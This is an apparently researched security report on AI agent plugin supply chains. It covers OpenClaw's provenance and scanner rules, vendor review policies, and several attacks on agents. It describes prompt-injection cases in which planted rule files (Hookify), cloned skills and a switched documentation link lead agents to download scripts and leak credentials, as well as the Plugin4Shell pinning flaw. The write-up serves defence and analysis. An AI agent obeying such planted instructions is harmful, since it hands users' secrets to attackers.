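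Comparing a file's hash with the one ClawHub recorded can reveal that someone replaced the file after the hash was recorded, but not who wrote it. A malicious plugin uploaded by its own author will match its recorded hash. A matching hash is evidence that a package is official only if the expected value comes from the official publisher.

The platform also has to perform the check. GitHub's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* describes a flaw that let OpenClaw versions up to 2026.4.1 install ClawHub plugins without enforcing the hashes. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.8.

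OpenClaw version 2026.5.3 addressed a problem with npm labels such as "latest", which can move from one version of a package to another. OpenClaw could check the version behind a label and then install a different one if the label moved in between. It now pins the installation to the exact version it checked and refuses the package if the version or hash has changed.

OpenClaw's official catalogue connects these technical checks to the platform's developers by matching an id such as `discord` to a particular package, so the user doesn't have to judge who owns the name. But an entry doesn't always mean that OpenClaw's developers wrote the plugin. The catalogue also lists plugins for the Chinese services WeCom and Yuanbao, which the release notes describe as both "third-party" and "official". OpenClaw's later rules for capability consent avoid this ambiguity by exempting only the catalogue's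 verified first-party plugins.

The download source alone is weak evidence that a package is official, since ClawHub and npm both host packages by strangers. It becomes useful when combined with the catalogue. If the catalogue lists a package on npm, a folder of the same name on the user's desktop doesn't match the entry.

### The scanner exemption of May 2026

OpenClaw's developers had to decide how much of this evidence to require when they began distributing official plugins separately. The Discord plugin had previously come inside OpenClaw's core package, so there was no separate installation to scan.

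From version 2026.5.2 the developers published the Discord plugin as its own npm package, and in 2026.5.3 they removed it from the core. They moved other plugins in the same period, but kept Matrix and Mattermost in the core for the time being. As a result, official plugins now went through the same installer as third-party ones, which included a scanner for dangerous code patterns.

The scanner soon flagged official plugins. A Discord plugin has to read a secret token and use it to contact Discord's servers. Code that steals credentials also reads a secret and makes a network request, so anyone who installed `@openclaw/discord` saw a warning about credential harvesting. The official Codex plugin would not install from npm unless the user overrode the safety check.

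The plugin for Feishu, a workplace messaging service, triggered a similar false warning because it read a timeout setting from the computer's environment variables in the same place as its network code. Programs often keep secrets in environment variables, so the scanner treated reading them alongside network code as suspicious. The warning stopped after the developers separated the two pieces of code. A malicious author could presumably separate real credential theft from its network code in the same way.

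Rewriting every official plugin to suit the scanner would have been slow, and the developers mostly exempted official installs instead. The exemptions covered packages that matched the official catalogue, optional plugins that users selected during set-up, and updates that replaced a plugin from the old core package with its new npm version.

The exemption meant that OpenClaw had to decide which installs counted as official. At first, a user could type the npm name of an official package and OpenClaw would skip the scan based on the name alone. The risk was probably small, because npm restricts the `@openclaw` scope to its owner and an outsider could not simply upload a counterfeit `@openclaw/discord`. But OpenClaw was relying on npm's check and had no evidence of its own that the package was official.

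Version 2026.5.3 therefore required what the release notes call "OpenClaw-owned install provenance". An install qualified if it came through OpenClaw's catalogue, its set-up process or its repair tool, Doctor. Typing the package's npm name no longer qualified it for the exemption, so the same package could be treated differently depending on how the user requested it. The route matters because when a request starts from the catalogue, OpenClaw has chosen the package itself and can record that choice.

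The developers also reconsidered whether to trust the updates that moved plugins out of the core. The notes for 2026.5.3 list one change that made these updates trusted and another that returned them to normal scanning. According to the second entry, OpenClaw had been granting official trust "without artifact provenance", meaning without evidence that tied the downloaded file to its official source. The old plugin's official status didn't prove that the new file was official.

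OpenClaw soon went back to treating the migrations as trusted in version 2026.5.4, this time because some official packages existed only as prerelease versions, which the installer was rejecting as unsafe. The release notes include no new evidence about the files for this change. The same release also turned off dangerous-pattern warnings for trusted official npm installs, so the migrations probably escaped those warnings again. The developers seem to have known what better evidence would look like but accepted weaker evidence so that upgrades would work.

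An exemption of this kind is reasonable when a scanner mistakes a plugin's ordinary work for theft, but it also hides correct findings. ClawHub's *Openclaw Discord 2026.5.26.Tgz*, the registry's own audit of a later version of the official Discord plugin, found no sign of malware but reported that an inspection function exposed live Discord credentials. It advised users to give the bot as few permissions as possible and to replace any token that might have leaked. This is useful to know before installing the plugin, even if its developers are honest.

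### Four installs under the rules of autumn 2026

By the autumn, OpenClaw had documented separate rules for each source of plugins. The table compares four ways to install a plugin. Each command shown goes after `openclaw plugins install`, and the calendar packages are invented.

| Package | Command ends with | What happens first | Official trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official plugin by its id | `discord` | OpenClaw finds the id among its bundled plugins or in its official catalogue | yes |
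| Community package on ClawHub | `@example-org/calendar` | OpenClaw shows ClawHub's audit, and the user gives any capability consent the plugin needs | no |
| Arbitrary npm package | `npm:example-calendar` | the user confirms the source and gives any capability consent | no |
| Local copy of an official plugin | `-l ./discord` | the user confirms the source and gives any capability consent | no |

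In the first case, the short id refers to the official plugin only if the user adds no version or tag. OpenClaw looks for `discord@1.2.3` on ClawHub, as it would for any other package. Its search command adds `@latest` to the names of community packages that have no scope, so a user who copies the suggested command for a community package called `discord` won't get the official plugin by accident.

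The official plugin needs no capability consent, and a direct install skips ClawHub's release check. The user would not see an audit like the one about Discord credentials unless they opened the plugin's listing. OpenClaw does check official packages installed through a Claw, which can install several plugins in one batch. The user must then acknowledge any finding that calls for review.

OpenClaw checks ClawHub's record of the community calendar plugin's release before downloading it, and prints the result with a link to the details. It refuses a release that ClawHub has blocked. If the package isn't on ClawHub, OpenClaw stops and does not look for the same name on npm. Otherwise, an attacker could register the missing name on npm and wait for somebody to install it by mistake.

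An arbitrary npm package has no ClawHub audit. OpenClaw warns the user about the package's origin and asks for confirmation, or requires the `--force` option if a script installs it. Neither the confirmation nor the option makes the package official. Users can add `--pin` to record the exact version. OpenClaw's graphical interface doesn't offer arbitrary npm packages, so users must install them from the command line.

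OpenClaw treats some npm packages as official. When a channel fails to start because its plugin is an untrusted local copy, one remedy OpenClaw lists is installing the official npm package. OpenClaw presumably identifies such a package by matching the recorded install to its catalogue.

The local copy is the most surprising case, because it may contain the same code as the official plugin. Suppose a developer downloads the Discord plugin's source, corrects a spelling mistake and links OpenClaw to the folder. The plugin still has the official name and an official-looking manifest, but OpenClaw requires capability consent, as it would for any third-party plugin. If the channel needs trusted status, for example to use a queue that preserves incoming messages, it stays blocked, even with `--force`. Doctor then shows the reason and how to fix it.

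OpenClaw's caution makes sense because anyone can copy a plugin's name and manifest along with the rest of its files. The folder's location doesn't show who last changed the code. The `-l` option also makes OpenClaw load the plugin from the original folder instead of making its own copy, so somebody could edit the code after installation. Comparing every file with the official release during installation wouldn't detect those later edits.

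This argument is weaker for an unmodified archive that OpenClaw copies into its own storage. OpenClaw could compare hashes to check that the archive matched the official release, then trust it without much risk. It doesn't do this, which makes the rule simpler than it needs to be. The rule mostly burdens developers who test their own changes.

Files on the user's disk can be official if OpenClaw put them there. Some macOS builds of OpenClaw include official plugins built from the same version of the source code, and OpenClaw installs these without contacting a registry. It also trusts the plugins in its core package. In both cases it relies on correctly identifying its own folder, and several flaws in the spring of 2026 showed how an attacker could interfere with that.

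### How a downloaded project could subvert the decision

An agent works in a folder called the workspace. Developers often copy a project from GitHub and start an agent inside it, so a stranger may have written everything in the workspace.

According to GitLab's *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr* (2026), an advisory of 13 March, early versions of OpenClaw automatically loaded any plugin in the workspace's `.openclaw/extensions/` folder. If a user copied a project containing a malicious plugin and ran OpenClaw there, the plugin ran too, even though the user had not installed it or decided to trust it.

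CVE-2026-41396 allowed a malicious plugin to take the place of an official one. OpenClaw located its bundled plugins through the environment variable `OPENCLAW_BUNDLED_PLUGINS_DIR`, and it also read environment variables from a `.env` file in the workspace. An attacker could put a folder of malicious plugins in a project and set the variable to that folder in the project's `.env` file. When the user started OpenClaw in the project, it would treat the attacker's plugins as its bundled plugins.

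OpenClaw trusted bundled plugins because of their location, and the project could change that location, so the attacker didn't need to forge a signature or get a package into the official catalogue. Checking each bundled plugin against a list of hashes would have exposed the substitution, provided the project could not replace the list as well.

VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-41396* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. OpenClaw's maintainers also rated it high, rather than critical, because the attacker needed the user to load a hostile workspace, according to GitHub's *GHSA-QCJ9-WWGW-6GM8* (2026). That requirement makes an attack harder, but only slightly so against developers who try out unfamiliar projects every week. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had no record of exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 29 April.

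OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-41396 in version 2026.3.31, but other variables could still be exploited in the same way. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a related flaw, fixed in 2026.4.9, in which a `.env` file could change where OpenClaw looked for updates and how it found packages on ClawHub. An attacker who controlled those settings could make the download source less reliable as evidence that a package is official. GitLab's *GHSA-hxvm-xjvf-93f3* (2026), dated 25 April, reported that OpenClaw still reserved too few of its own variable names. For example, a project could set `OPENCLAW_GIT_DIR` and potentially influence an update from source code.

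Another group of flaws involved plugin ids. When a user sets up a messaging channel such as Discord, OpenClaw looks for the plugin that provides it. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-41295* (2026) describes a flaw that let a workspace plugin claim the id of a built-in channel and run during set-up or login, before the user had trusted it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33552*, which appears to describe the same flaw, adds that the plugin could run even while disabled. In version 2026.4.2, OpenClaw began ignoring untrusted workspace plugins when choosing a channel's plugin.

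That fix left open a second route to the same result, CVE-2026-43571. Channel set-up also searched a catalogue of available plugins, and this search could return a workspace plugin ahead of the bundled one. If a user copied a project containing a plugin that used Discord's id, then asked OpenClaw to set up Discord, OpenClaw could load the project's plugin inside the Gateway instead of the official one.

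VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-43571* (2026) scores this flaw at 7.7. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.10. According to GitHub's *GHSA-82QX-6VJ7-P8M2* (2026), set-up now searches trusted catalogue locations and excludes workspace plugins where they should not appear in the results.

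## What review official, partner and community packages receive

Reliably recognising an official package is useful only if the label reflects some real checking. OpenClaw gives its exemptions only to plugins its own developers vouch for, but other platforms use "official", "partner", "verified" and "community" for very different amounts of review.

This section compares five companies. Anthropic makes Claude Code, Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and Dify makes a platform for building AI applications. OpenAI runs one plugin directory for its chatbot ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released an agent platform called Harness in August 2026 and is still planning its plugin store.

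| Catalogue | Who may publish | Review before listing | Review of updates | What the platform disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, official | publishers Anthropic selects | Anthropic's own selection | ongoing reviews, with no promise to check each update | control over plugins' contents |
| Anthropic, community | anyone whose plugin passes | automated validation and safety screening | the catalogue fixes one exact version | control over plugins' contents |
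| Claude Code marketplace added by a user | anyone | none by Anthropic | up to the marketplace's owner | control over plugins' contents |
| Cursor | a small group of trusted partners | manual | manual, for every update | the risk of installing |
| Dify | anyone who submits a package | automated checks, then human reviewers | the same checks for each submitted version | any warranty |
| OpenAI | verified people and businesses | automated checks and a review team | new checks for each package, daily scans of remote tools | endorsement |
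| DeepSeek Harness, before its store opens | anyone | none | none | the job of reviewing plugins, which it leaves to users |

### From manual review to a GitHub tag

Cursor has the strictest rule. According to its *Marketplace security*, staff review every plugin and every update by hand for security, data handling and quality. All plugins must be open source, and they consist largely of text files, templates and scripts, with no compiled programs, so a reviewer can read everything. Users still install plugins at their own risk, and Cursor recommends reading the source code first.

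Cursor can do this because it accepts plugins from only a few partners. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板*, a Chinese technology site's survey from late August, counted 2,282 Claude Code plugins in catalogues that Anthropic runs. At half an hour each, reading them all would take 1,141 hours. Harness had about 35,000 third-party plugins by November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). Those would take 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of one person's full-time work, not counting updates.

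Anthropic runs two plugin catalogues. It chooses the plugins in the official one, which Claude Code users have from the start. Developers can't apply to the official catalogue, because Anthropic's submission forms lead only to the community one. Community plugins must pass automated screening, and users have to add that catalogue themselves.

Users can also add marketplaces unaffiliated with Anthropic. Anyone can create one by putting a correctly formatted file in a code repository or at a web address, as Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* explains. Before installation, Claude Code lists the commands, hooks and servers that a plugin will add. The list shows that a calendar plugin includes a hook, for example, but not what the hook does.

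Anthropic's directory policy bans hidden or encoded instructions, advertising and sponsored content. The money-radar skill, which earned its publisher commissions through referral links, would almost certainly break the advertising rule. Anthropic promises initial and ongoing reviews in the policy, but accepts no obligation in its directory terms to monitor what it lists. The two statements are compatible, but users can't count on Anthropic having reviewed a plugin recently.

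OpenAI appears to require more of publishers than Anthropic does for its community catalogue. Publishers must verify their identity as a person or business before submitting anything, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. Automated checks then examine the plugin's description and skills. If the plugin uses a remote MCP server, the publisher must show that they control the server's domain by posting a code there, and OpenAI scans the server's tools.

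The publisher of such a plugin also gives OpenAI's review team a test account, a video and eight test cases. Five are tasks the plugin should perform, and three are requests it should not carry out. For example, a calendar plugin might have to move an appointment in one test and decline to transfer money in another.

These tests are good at finding plugins that don't work. They are weaker against a dishonest publisher, who can choose five tasks that the plugin performs perfectly. Reviewers see the remote server's answers but not its code. Plugins that contain only skills don't need the test cases or the video, though OpenAI still scans the skills.

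OpenAI's directory does not accept plugins with lifecycle hooks, but publishers can distribute them for manual installation in the Codex desktop app. The rule keeps a risky type of code out of the directory, but people who want these plugins have to install them without the directory's review.

Dify takes submissions through a public GitHub repository. Dify's *Trust Is Not a Badge* (2026) describes automated checks for leaked passwords, compiled programs, vulnerable dependencies and the web domains a plugin contacts. A definite failure stops publication, while an ambiguous finding goes to a human reviewer as a warning. Dify checks the package again after accepting it, just before upload.

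These checks are partly meant to catch careless mistakes. Dify has received packages containing developers' `.env` files, which often hold passwords, and copies of entire programming environments. Dify plans to show users a security grade from S (the best) to C for the current version of each plugin, with a separate label for versions it hasn't scanned. In August the grades were still under development.

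In August, Harness had almost no entry requirements for community plugins. A GitHub repository only needed the tag `dsh-plugin` to appear in the list that DeepSeek links from its website. 雷峰网 found no signing, no list of recommended plugins and no channel for reporting security problems. The fourth result in the list was a résumé builder from 2020, six years older than Harness. An outside project had rejected 1,883 tagged repositories and published its reasons. Of those repositories, 1,752 couldn't be installed as Harness plugins.

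Users have partly filled the gap themselves. The most downloaded Harness plugin in August was an unofficial store for finding other plugins. By October, DeepSeek had added an experimental feature for browsing and installing plugins from third-party indexes, according to 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026). The operator of each index decides what to check.

DeepSeek has said it will build an official marketplace and improve plugin security. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026) describes a place where developers can upload plugins and users can find them, but doesn't mention any review rules. Without such rules, "official" would mean only that DeepSeek runs the store. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* gives sound advice to install only reviewed plugins from trusted sources, but few users can follow it.

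### Who gets Anthropic's malware scan

In November 2026, Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* reported that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only for companies that pay for its Enterprise plan. The smaller Team plan accepts companies with as few as two people. Enterprise requires at least 20 seats, so a company of ten would have to pay for twice as many as it needs.

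Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* says the scanner is available only on Enterprise plans, at no extra cost. It checks third-party skills and plugins when somebody uploads or edits them, usually within two minutes. Anthropic doesn't explain why other plans are excluded. The reason may be the computing power that scanning uses, or the common practice among companies of keeping security features for their most expensive plans, but both explanations are guesses.

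Anthropic also screens every plugin in its community catalogue, which isn't limited to Enterprise customers, so Novaknown's broadest claim goes too far. If an employee of a ten-person company on the Team plan finds a calendar skill on a website and uploads it to Claude, the scanner won't check it. But a calendar plugin that the employee installs from the community catalogue in Claude Code will already have passed Anthropic's screening. The lack of a scan for uploaded files is still a serious gap for small companies, because those files can come from anywhere.

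Even the Enterprise plan doesn't scan everything. The scanner skips MCP servers and anything that was in the organisation before scanning began. It also doesn't cover organisations that use their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or have a configuration for HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. A hospital on the Enterprise plan could therefore get no scan. Anthropic doesn't explain these exclusions either, though the scanner has to copy each file temporarily, which may conflict with strict data-handling rules.

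Novaknown contrasts Anthropic with Microsoft, which scans and signs every extension in its VS Code editor's marketplace, free for all users. The comparison is fair on signing. On scanning, Microsoft's closest equivalent is Anthropic's screening of its community catalogue, because both check what a public store distributes, whereas Anthropic's Enterprise scanner examines files that customers upload to their own accounts.

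### Red Hat's criticism of Claude Code

In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, an August 2026 guide from the software company Red Hat, Benjamin Kapner wrote that Claude Code's marketplace had no central vetting, code signing or sandbox. Kapner also wrote that users couldn't pin a plugin to a version, so anyone reinstalling it would get the latest published code. Red Hat sells signing tools, so it has a commercial interest in code signing.

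Anthropic warns in its documentation that plugins can run any code on the user's machine with the user's privileges, and that it can't verify that they work as intended. The documentation doesn't describe any system of publisher signatures.

The criticism of vetting and pinning is correct for many of the marketplaces that users add themselves, but too broad for Anthropic's own. Anthropic selects the official plugins and screens the community ones. The community catalogue also ties each plugin to a specific Git commit, a saved state of its code identified by a hash. If the developer publishes new code, someone installing from the catalogue still gets the version listed there. However, a plugin can contact a remote server whose behaviour changes while the plugin's files stay the same. Anthropic's page is undated, so it may describe arrangements newer than Kapner's guide.

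Kapner's strongest example is Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. The security company Pluto Security found that Hookify read rule files from the project folder and passed their contents to Claude through a channel the model trusted. An attacker could plant a rule file in a project and steer the agent of any Hookify user who opened that project. The researchers tried five planted files on Claude Opus 4.6, and all five made it leak environment variables and local secrets.

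Anthropic closed the report because it considered this intended behaviour. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder, and Anthropic held that someone who says yes also trusts the instructions inside. The flaws that OpenClaw fixed in the spring differed because they let a project's plugins run before the user had trusted them.

Anthropic's rule is consistent, but it relies heavily on one dialog box. A developer who trusts a folder so that Claude can edit the code probably doesn't expect this to give the project's authors a way to obtain passwords. Hookify contained no malware, so a reviewer looking for malicious code would have had no reason to reject it.

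### What "verified" can mean

A platform that calls a plugin "verified" may have checked who published it or what it contains. One check doesn't imply the other, and neither means that the platform will take responsibility if something goes wrong, though users may assume it will.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require publishers to confirm their identity and any business they claim to represent. This makes impersonation harder and gives investigators someone to contact after an attack. If ClawHub had required the same, the people who published 23 plugins under official-looking names would have had to show a connection with OpenClaw or ClawHub.

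Confirming a publisher's identity reveals little about its code, however. Dify gives the example of LottieFiles, which makes animation software. Attackers used phishing to take over the npm account of one of its authorised developers, then published three malicious versions of its package. Because the account and the company were both genuine, a platform that checked only the publisher's identity would have had no reason to stop those versions.

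Checking the package itself provides better evidence, but only about the version reviewed and the problems the reviewer looked for. Anthropic says a pass from its scanner means the scanner found no sign that the plugin was built to misuse its access. A plugin that passes could still include a skill that deletes the wrong appointments because of a mistake in its instructions.

Platforms are most cautious about accepting responsibility. Anthropic's directory terms require developers to cover the company against claims arising from their software, which protects Anthropic but not the people who install the software. Cursor expects authors to fix reported problems and removes dangerous plugins in the meantime, but users install plugins at their own risk. OpenAI forbids developers to suggest that it made or endorsed their plugins.

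Even a plugin labeled "official" may not be actively maintained. At the end of July, 263 entries in Dify's marketplace had the Official label, but Dify's reviewers reported only 99 plugins as actively maintained. Dify warns that the two figures measure different things, and the 99 may include plugins without the label. Even if all 99 were official, 164 official entries (62%) would not be among those reported as maintained.

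Dify's planning figures help to explain the shortfall. Keeping an official label on a listing takes almost no work, but Dify estimates that the simplest plugins need one or two person-days of maintenance every three months, and the most demanding need six to ten. Even at the lowest rate, 99 plugins would take 99 person-days a quarter. Dify's planning scenarios allow for 30, 60 or 120 person-days, so only the largest would be enough.

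Users can reasonably treat a reviewed plugin as less likely to be malicious than an unreviewed one, but how much less likely depends on the review, and users can seldom find out what the reviewer did. Reviewers also can't account for what each user will connect to the plugin. For example, a harmless plugin that publishes notes on the web may be a poor choice for a law firm whose notes contain clients' secrets.

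### Approved lists and private registries

An organisation can make that judgement itself by keeping an approved list of packages its staff may install. It can also run a private registry, a catalogue for its own staff that may hold copies of the approved packages. If the list gives only a package's name and outside address, staff may install a newer version that nobody in the organisation has read. Keeping copies avoids this.

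In Claude Code, administrators can restrict which marketplaces their staff may add, but allowing a marketplace makes every plugin in it available. An organisation that wants to approve plugins one at a time can host its own marketplace, as Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains.

Commercial products offer similar controls. Allen (2026), in *How to secure your organization's agent plugins in Posit Package Manager*, describes a registry that combines public and internal plugins behind a login and pins them to a snapshot the organisation controls. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes one that scans skills at upload and applies the customer's existing security policies to the results. Both companies describe their own products, so their pages are evidence of what the tools are meant to do, not of how well they work.

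Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends that, before approving a skill, an organisation read every file in it, run its scripts in a sandbox, and check for network connections, stored passwords and instructions to hide actions from the user. Someone other than the skill's author should review it. The organisation also needs to record each skill's purpose, owner, version and dependencies in an internal registry, and repeat the full security review for every update.

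Reviewing every update soon takes a lot of time. If a company approves 40 plugins, each plugin has one update a month, and each review takes two hours, the reviews would take 80 hours a month. That is about half of one person's working time, not counting new requests. The company could save time by approving fewer plugins or skipping minor updates.

Skipping or delaying updates is also risky. If the company refreshes its registry once a month and a plugin's developers fix a security flaw the day after, staff may use the vulnerable version for another four weeks. A faster procedure for urgent fixes would shorten the wait, but reviewers would have less time to notice a malicious update presented as a fix. Long delays may also tempt staff to install plugins on personal accounts, where the list doesn't apply.

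The full procedure is probably unrealistic for a company of ten. Novaknown suggests that small companies turn off skills created by staff and have one person read each skill before sharing it with everyone. This is easier to enforce than asking every employee to read code. It also limits the number of skills to what one person has time to read, which may be enough for a company with a calendar, a mailbox and a few documents to manage.

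## How an approved package can change after review

When someone at a ten-person company reviews a skill, they can judge only the files as they are that day. Staff may install the skill a month later and use it for a year, and later changes may go unreviewed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It affects ordinary software too, but agents make it worse because they often look things up on the internet while they work and follow instructions they find there.

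Suppose a company approves version 1.4 of a calendar plugin. The developer may later publish version 1.5, with code that nobody at the company has read. Even if the plugin's files stay the same, a web page or server that the agent consults may start returning different content. Or someone may replace the approved files, so that staff who request version 1.4 get different code.

### New versions from genuine publishers

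ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes an attack on users of `@memtensor/memos-cloud-openclaw-plugin`, an OpenClaw plugin that gives agents long-term memory. Attackers reportedly obtained publishing tokens through the plugin maker's release process on GitHub, then published malicious versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25. These contained a program that stole cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials. The program ran when the Gateway started or when the agent recalled a memory.

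In May, attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, an official Microsoft package for Python with about 417,000 downloads a month. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, they were on PyPI for only a few hours before being withdrawn. As in the LottieFiles attack, the publisher was genuine, so an accurate "official" label would not have protected anyone who installed them.

### Cloned skills that later turned malicious

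Attackers without a stolen account can copy someone else's work and wait before changing it. On 2 July 2026, a GitHub user called karli-paperclip copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into an organisation with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the web company Vercel, and one of them showed 2,264 installs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* found that the skill files were still identical to the originals at that point.

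On 11 July the attacker added a set-up guide in seven places. It instructed agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The listings kept their names and existing installs, and that day the leading skill ranked eighth on the registry's trending list.

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and they directed the agent to the set-up guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. Anyone who read only the main file would have found no malicious command.

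The researchers noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of being told, 22 days after the skills became malicious. The same attacker put two packages on PyPI, where outsiders identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Amazon's automated scanning service was among those that reported the first. PyPI probably benefits from having more outsiders who watch new releases.

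Zenity Labs gives the skills' total as more than 1.7 million installs, which is the sum of the install counters that skills.sh displayed for each skill. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* has "downloads" in its headline instead, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* also explains the figure as aggregate downloads. The total isn't a count of people, and Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were. It also includes installs from before 11 July, while the skill files were still harmless.

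The total appears to greatly overstate the skills' reach. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six trending skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, so most users, or scripts, apparently installed the whole set at once. Several individual counters later stood near 300,000, which may be closer to the number of separate installations. The number of people is probably lower still, since one person can install the set several times and publishers can inflate such counters.

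### A harmless skill with a changeable link

In June 2026 the security company AIR tested whether a skill could become dangerous without any change to its files. Its researchers wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which asked users about their brand and built a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. They said the preparation took less than an hour.

AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace on GitHub that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. According to The Hacker News (2026), the marketplace accepted it after a few days, and those stars made the skill look more credible. AIR then ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who were less likely than programmers to read a skill's instructions.

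The skill's instructions were to treat a documentation site as the authority on Stitch, install whatever was missing and not bother the user with technical details. It contained no installation steps of its own. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, notes that a legitimate skill for new software could reasonably contain the same instructions. The only problem was the site's address, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

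At first the address led to the real Stitch documentation. Several scanners, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, examined the skill's files and marked it safe. After many people had installed the skill, AIR added instructions to the page for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR used these messages to count the agents it had reached and reported about 26,000, some of them on corporate accounts. This is a better measure than a download count because it includes only agents that ran the script. Unless AIR removed duplicates, the figure could still exceed the number of users if some agents ran the script twice or some users had several agents.

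Hoppe confirmed how the demonstration worked by tracing the submission, the marketplace's review and the skill file on GitHub. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure of 26,000, the corporate accounts or AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. AIR also had a commercial interest in the demonstration, as it was launching a managed marketplace for skills. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* that in September AIR announced $50 million in funding for a firewall that checks agents' plugins. By then AIR was writing that it had "seized control" of the agents, although its script had only collected an email address from each.

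The skill was still on GitHub on 23 September. Anyone who installed it then was relying on AIR to keep the page harmless and to keep paying for the domain, since a stranger could register it if AIR let it lapse.

Links can also become harmful without the skill author intending it. Documentation often uses placeholder addresses instead of real ones in examples. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found such addresses redirecting visitors to scams. The addresses appeared in 349 skills and in 359,000 files on GitHub. An agent may never open an example address, so 349 is the number of skills with a bad link, not the number of attacks.

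A remote MCP server's responses can change in the same way, and Red Hat Developer (2026) notes that such a change triggers no review or automated check.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning is the usual protection against unwanted changes to a package's own files. The catalogue records an exact version, often as the 40-character hash of a Git commit, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, described pinned installs as unaffected by later changes in the repository.

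On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in commit pinning in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, each agent requested the pinned commit but did not check that the files it received belonged to that commit. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still treat it as the pinned version.

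An attacker might be the plugin's author, someone who stole the author's password or a new owner of the repository. AIR says that the repositories of 925 skills already in use were taken over, affecting 134,000 agents, but these are also the company's own figures. The victim needed only to have installed a plugin from a marketplace. Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. A harmless plugin could therefore become malicious without the user clicking anything.

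Organisations that reviewed a plugin and pinned the reviewed commit were also exposed, because they relied on the check that the agents had left out. Anthropic's community catalogue, which pins each plugin to one commit, relied on it too.

AIR's own analysis implies that fewer agents were affected than the millions in its headline. AIR says a marketplace could limit the form of the attack that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, so GitHub-hosted plugins were apparently not open to that form. Because so many plugins are hosted on GitHub, most users were probably not exposed. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw that the restriction wouldn't stop.

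Plugin4Shell was not the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, although AIR describes it that way. OpenClaw had earlier made a closely related mistake by failing to enforce hashes on ClawHub downloads. A researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab reported the flaw, and GitHub published the advisory, GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp, on 9 April. The flaw scores 7.1 out of 10 under one version of the standard severity scale and 6.9 under a newer one. The older score is more realistic for plugins that run inside the Gateway, because it counts stolen data and disruption as well as the risk that an attacker alters something, which is all the newer score counts.

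AIR had told the four vendors about Plugin4Shell in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found that the release notes listed nine changes but not the fix. OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly. AIR reported no fix for Copilot, and Digital Matters found no sign of one on 27 September. Google decided not to patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. It had already moved consumer users to the program's successor, Antigravity CLI.

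As of 18 September, none of the four had published a security advisory. The flaw also had no CVE number, the standard identifier for known vulnerabilities. A company that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install Claude Code 2.1.179 quickly.

### Which defence catches which change

| Defence | New version | Changed page or server | Substituted file |
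|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | holds it back until someone moves the pin | no effect | works only if the agent checks what it received |
| Hash checked on arrival | catches it if the expected hash dates from the review | no effect | catches it |
| Signed release | catches it if the attacker can't sign as the publisher | no effect, unless the publisher signs that content too | catches it if the attacker can't sign as the publisher |
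| Repeated scan | may catch it | may catch it if the scanner opens the link | may catch it if the scanner examines the user's copy |
| Renewed consent | catches it only if it declares more access | no effect | catches it only if it declares more access |
| Recall | limits the harm after discovery | limits the harm after discovery | limits the harm after discovery |

Pinning a version from before the attack would have protected users of the MemTensor plugin. But pinning preserves whatever version the user chose, so anyone who first pinned the cloned Paperclip skills after 11 July would have kept the malicious version.

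If the company records the calendar plugin's hash when it reviews the plugin, any package substituted later will fail the hash check. A hash that the registry supplies for the newest version does not protect against a malicious update.

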